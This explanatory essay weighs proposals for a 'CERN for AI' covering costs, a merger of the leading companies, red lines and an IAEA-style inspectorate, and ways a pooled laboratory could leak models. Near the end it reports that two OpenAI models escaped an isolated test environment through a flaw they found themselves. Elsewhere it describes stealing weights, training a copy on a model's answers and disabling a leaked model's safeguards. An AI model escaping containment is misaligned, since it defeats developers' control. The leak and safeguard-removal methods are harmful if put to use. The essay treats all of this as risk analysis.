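A laboratory planned around 2024 costs would be too small before it opened, because the clusters for the next generation of models already exist. Epoch AI puts the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion, close to what Belfield expected for the GPT-6 generation. By November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had overtaken it as the largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

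### Who can afford to go alone

European states pooled their money for CERN because of its high cost, so a higher cost is an odd reason not to pool. If CERN's members split the $8.5 billion annual cost of a gigawatt data centre in the same proportions as CERN's budget, Germany would pay about $1.7 billion a year, roughly what all of CERN costs now. Poland would pay about $280 million and Estonia about $14 million. This would be a major but not impossible expense for Germany, and Estonia would get a share in a machine it could never buy alone. CERN's present budget could not fund a frontier laboratory, but sharing the cost of one would still be possible.

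A more serious difficulty is that the largest companies can afford frontier AI equipment alone, even though most states cannot. Premise 1 requires the equipment to be too expensive for any one actor. Governments can also rent a frontier model for a tiny fraction of what it would cost to build one, whereas nobody sold physicists access to a better collider than CERN's. A pooled laboratory therefore has to offer something that renting does not, such as independence from foreign suppliers or research that companies have no reason to fund.

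Companies may not always be able to pay for frontier AI alone. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Belfield thinks a trillion-dollar cluster would probably be too expensive for companies to build without help from states. Premise 1 would then be true of AI, and there would be an economic argument for version (a) as well as a safety one. For now, the companies do not need a merger and would give up a great deal by joining one.

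The objections are strongest against version (b) if it aims to match the leading companies. It would have to outbid them for staff and spend many times CERN's budget every year, and its members could still buy a better model from someone else. It makes more sense as a way to keep some expertise and computing power under European control, even if its models are second-best.

Version (c) could work with much less. CERN's yearly spending of $1.75 billion would pay for about a fifth of a one-gigawatt data centre for a year. That is twice the size of the cluster Belfield forecasts for the GPT-5 generation, though it would leave nothing for salaries.

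## A laboratory built for capability, and the spread of dangerous knowledge

CERN exists to reach higher energies and find new particles, but many supporters of a CERN for AI worry that AI is already advancing too fast to control. A laboratory that copied CERN's purpose would speed AI up, and if it also copied CERN's publication rule, it would give the results to everyone. Critics who deny premise 4 object to both the acceleration and the open publication.

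### One more laboratory in the race

Capability is an explicit goal of the European proposals. Hoos and Irgens want a research centre that can "restore Europe's technological sovereignty". The Centre for Future Generations hopes for more trustworthy AI and a self-sustaining European technology industry. These aims are partly compatible, because understanding models better can make them both safer and more capable. But if a safety problem turned up just before a launch, the laboratory's managers would face the same pressure to go ahead as managers at a company.

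Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), calls a CERN for AI "a distraction" in *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform* on LessWrong. He considers version (b), a new public laboratory, politically realistic, but expects it to stay two or three generations behind the leading companies, so it would add a competitor without making the others safer. Version (c), the safety centre, would produce research that no company had to act on. Segerie would support version (a) if it combined a merger of the leading companies with a pause, but he doesn't expect this to happen. He thinks the heads of these companies have too much ego, and that merging them would be far harder than founding a new institution.

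Brundage, who favours a merger, suggests starting small. One company could commit 1% of its computing power to the joint project, a second could match it, and the first could then go up to 3%. Each could also make its commitment conditional on enough others joining, so that none took a large risk alone. Pauses have also become slightly less far-fetched. In August 2026, according to Segerie, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. But it acted alone and after a security incident, and commenters on LessWrong suspected that it gave up little by pausing.

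Bostrom points out that a merger could end the race only if nobody else were allowed to develop frontier models. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* describes a proposal with such a ban, called MAGIC (the Multilateral AGI Consortium), which would exempt only a single international facility. But if governments could enforce the ban, it would end the race with or without a shared laboratory.

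### Red lines first, then inspectors

Segerie therefore wants states to first agree on red lines that ban the most dangerous kinds and uses of AI, and then set up an inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. According to his CV (2026), he initiated the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal for governments to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026.

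Segerie argues that international rules usually develop in this order. The ozone treaties support his claim. The Vienna Convention of 1985 was a general agreement to protect the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol added limits on particular chemicals two years later. But his nuclear example reverses the order. States founded the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, so an institution can come before the main agreement it enforces.

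The Global Call doesn't specify any red lines. LessWrong commenter habryka complained about this, and Segerie replied that the wording had to come from negotiations and that including a specific line would probably have made the appeal fail. The campaign does list candidates, such as a ban on letting AI systems decide to launch nuclear weapons and a ban on the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. Applying the second ban would require measuring what an agent can do before its release.

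Critics have also attacked the analogy behind an AI inspectorate modeled on the IAEA. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argues that AI and nuclear technology are very different. An article in the American law and national security publication Lawfare examines how the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart dealt with Iran, Syria and Russia, and warns that an AI inspectorate would have to allow for the difficulties they met. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* concludes that such a body would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI.

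Ho and colleagues think that inspectors could find the largest projects because they need so much computing power. But they cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in four years, and inspectors who watched only the biggest data centres would miss it.

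Segerie himself doubts that a global standards body would have enough power over both the United States and China. He thinks a pause defined by computing power would be easier to enforce than rules that require officials to judge whether each company complies.

A laboratory might make such restrictions easier to accept. Ho and colleagues suggest that countries could get access to a joint project's technology in return for stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Belfield, in a project for the Future of Life Institute, likewise treats an inspectorate and a CERN for AI as reinforcing each other. Governments that give up their own frontier models will probably want something in exchange, so Segerie's order may be harder to follow than it looks.

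### Is research or enforcement the bottleneck?

Segerie's case depends on a premise he defends in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He argues that people already know many ways to make AI safer, but companies don't apply them and governments don't require companies to. If he is right, a laboratory that discovered more would do little good.

Segerie cites some evidence for this, a poster in which Kunal Singh and Stephen Casper traced 1,002 published findings from evaluations of AI models. Of these, 185 concerned a named company, and only one of those led to binding government action. In that case, Amazon had reported a way around a model's safeguards, and the American government responded by withdrawing Anthropic's Fable model for three weeks.

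But evaluations can be useful without any government action, for example if they persuade a company to delay a model. Regulators also need research to write rules they can enforce. One commenter gave the example of a law requiring models to reason in a form that people can monitor, which would be hard to enforce without a good test of whether a model does so.

Segerie accepts part of this. He writes that researchers still can't tell whether models are aligned, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intended, and that some research came too slowly to help with the EU's code of practice for AI companies. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research* describes a cycle in which research on risks leads to regulation, which then pays for research on the remaining questions, and argues that an international body is the best place to do this research.

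If research is the bottleneck, version (c) becomes much more attractive, because it could develop the tests that inspectors need. Version (b) gains less, since a laboratory generations behind would have trouble studying the newest dangers. Segerie's premise is most convincing for current models, where companies have neglected easy precautions. He grants that nobody knows how to align AI far more capable than people. Inspectors can't enforce an alignment method until somebody finds one, though they could enforce a halt in the meantime.

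Even if Segerie is right about enforcement, a CERN for AI is a distraction only if it takes money or attention away from red lines. By his own account, it is mostly people worried about AI safety who talk about an IAEA, and people concerned with European industry who talk about a CERN. A minister who wants a laboratory to help European industry might not otherwise spend the money on inspectors.

Chatham House has a different doubt about a research laboratory because it sees AI safety as partly a question of values and of how people use the technology. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applicants. Researchers can measure how often it turns down reliable borrowers from different groups, but no measurement can settle which idea of fairness the bank should follow. Other problems appear only once people use a system. Chatham House worries that technical fixes could distract from regulation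 and public debate, and wants people who study AI's social effects involved from the start. Inspectors who checked only data centres would miss these problems too.

### How a pooled laboratory could leak

A researcher can take an AI model out of a laboratory by copying its weights, which no physicist can do with CERN's collider. Ho and colleagues describe three ways people with access to a company's model could carry its abilities out of a joint safety project. Adopting CERN's rules on sharing would make some of these easier and could add a fourth.

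- People could copy the weights. Chatham House notes that researchers who design tests may need to copy a model, which could spread it before anyone has tested it properly.
- People could ask the model many questions and train another model on its answers. In 2023 a Stanford team used an OpenAI model's answers in this way to train a chatbot called Alpaca.
- People could learn how the developer designed and trained the model, and then build their own. If the laboratory published its methods, anyone with enough computing power could do this.
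- Member states could demand the model itself as their share of the results. A thief would then need to find only one member with poor security.

A leak of weights would also be permanent. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues explain in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that people who have the weights can disable a model's safeguards and train it further to make it more harmful. The developer can't take the model back. CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A member suspended from an AI laboratory could keep using the model if it already had the weights.

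The laboratory can't avoid the problem by working only on protective uses of AI. Ho and colleagues suggest that a joint project could use advanced models to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure, but they acknowledge that such protective uses would probably come from powerful general-purpose models that people could also misuse. An attacker could use the same model to find flaws to exploit.

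Seger and colleagues add that a joint safety project might discourage leading companies from doing their own safety research, since a company has less reason to pay for work that a public laboratory will do for free. They suggest that these companies could agree to spend a fixed share of their profits or research hours on safety, which would make it harder to leave the work to the laboratory.

### Limiting access

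Ho and colleagues propose three main safeguards. The project could restrict membership, for example by excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. It could also divide sensitive information so that no researcher saw more than necessary, and give each team only the access its work required. They think internal review could still subject the results to proper scientific scrutiny.

The table lists the access that Seger and colleagues think each kind of safety research needs, with the most obvious risk in each case.

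| Research | Access it needs | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing what a model can do** | Often only questions and answers | Someone trains a copy on the answers |
| **Changing how a model behaves** | Further training, perhaps through a controlled interface | Someone trains it to be more harmful |
| **Explaining how a model works inside** | All or nearly all of the model, including its weights | Someone copies the weights |

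Seger and colleagues suggest vetting researchers who do need the weights and marking each copy with a unique fingerprint, which could help identify the source of a leak. These measures would make careless copying less likely, but they would not stop a determined spy.

Restricting access also gives power to whoever grants it. A company that decides what outsiders may examine can steer them away from awkward questions, even if it never interferes with their conclusions. Seger and colleagues suggest that a body representing several interests could decide who gets access and how much. A pooled safety centre with legal backing could be that body.

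### One secure project or several racing firms

Brundage agrees that pooling could spread dangerous capabilities. If countries and companies combined their research before they had good security, he expects somebody would steal the results. His plan for a merged project therefore begins with secure chips and data centres, and aims for the highest of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. The members would then work on safety and agree on how much risk to accept before combining their efforts to build AI far more capable than people. Finally, they would share its benefits, partly by distributing weaker versions of the model.

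He argues that this would be safer than the current competition. The best security engineer in AI can now help only one company, which may not be the one with the most dangerous model. A merged project could use everyone's experts, and with a large lead it could slow down when it found a problem.

Whether a merger reduces the risk of theft can depend on how many companies join. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each have a 10% chance of losing their best model to theft in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If all five merge, the risk falls to 20% even if the joint project is twice as likely as a single company to lose its model because more people have access. But if only two merge into such a project and the other three carry on, the risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9³, or about 42%, which is no better than without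 the merger.

A thief could also learn more from a project that held everyone's secrets. Brundage suggests dividing knowledge of the algorithms among teams, to limit what any one leaker could reveal. He is unsure whether this would work, since too much division could make it hard for outsiders to trust the project. He also wants organisations such as the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, to test the project's defences regularly by attacking them. But other countries might then suspect that the American security services controlled the project.

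The laboratory's security would have to prevent models from escaping as well as protect against theft. In 2023, Seger and colleagues considered it speculative that a model might copy its own weights out of a laboratory. According to Segerie, OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a software flaw that the models had found themselves.

Concentrating AI in one project could also concentrate power. Brundage proposes keeping the technology in one place but spreading out control over it, and requiring wider approval for riskier decisions. He suggests giving some decisions to randomly chosen people, so that a member with a secret rival project could not use its votes to slow the others down.

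### What secrecy can still protect

Dangerous knowledge already spreads without a pooled laboratory. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the frontier by months. A catch-up laboratory of the kind Segerie expects from version (b) would have few capabilities worth stealing, because people could download something as good or better. This weakens the objection that version (b) would leak dangerous capabilities, but strengthens doubts about whether it is worth building.

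Version (a) would have more to protect, since its models would be at the frontier. But if developers of open-weight models stayed outside, they might soon release similar models, and the merged project's secrecy would delay the spread of dangerous knowledge by only a few months. Brundage replies that safety may depend on relative capability, because a project that stays well ahead can use its stronger models to defend against weaker ones. He concedes that this may not work for some abilities, such as designing new biological weapons, which could be dangerous however good the defenders' AI is.

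A laboratory with strict security would also lack much of what attracts scientists to CERN. In *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025), the physicist John Ellis writes that about 12,000 outside researchers from more than 100 countries carry out most of the projects at CERN, and that its distance from military research helped make it a global centre. CERN is also open with its software and hardware. A laboratory that vetted its visitors, excluded some countries and hid its methods would have a much smaller pool of researchers.

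The project could still be open in some ways, even though it would have to keep its model weights secret. Brundage wants it to be open about who can change a model's behaviour and to have outside experts criticise its security plans. It could also publish many of its safety methods. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar role for international bodies such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which would develop common ways to assess threats and publish guidance on preventing misuse.

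Version (c) would have less to leak if it kept no frontier models, but it would also learn less. Seger and colleagues point out that some abilities appear only in the largest models, and that smaller ones don't reliably show them even after training on the larger models' answers. Brundage suggests letting outside scientists study the most capable models on site or through specially designed interfaces. Like physicists at CERN, they would travel to use a system they could not take away, but they might not be free to publish everything they found.
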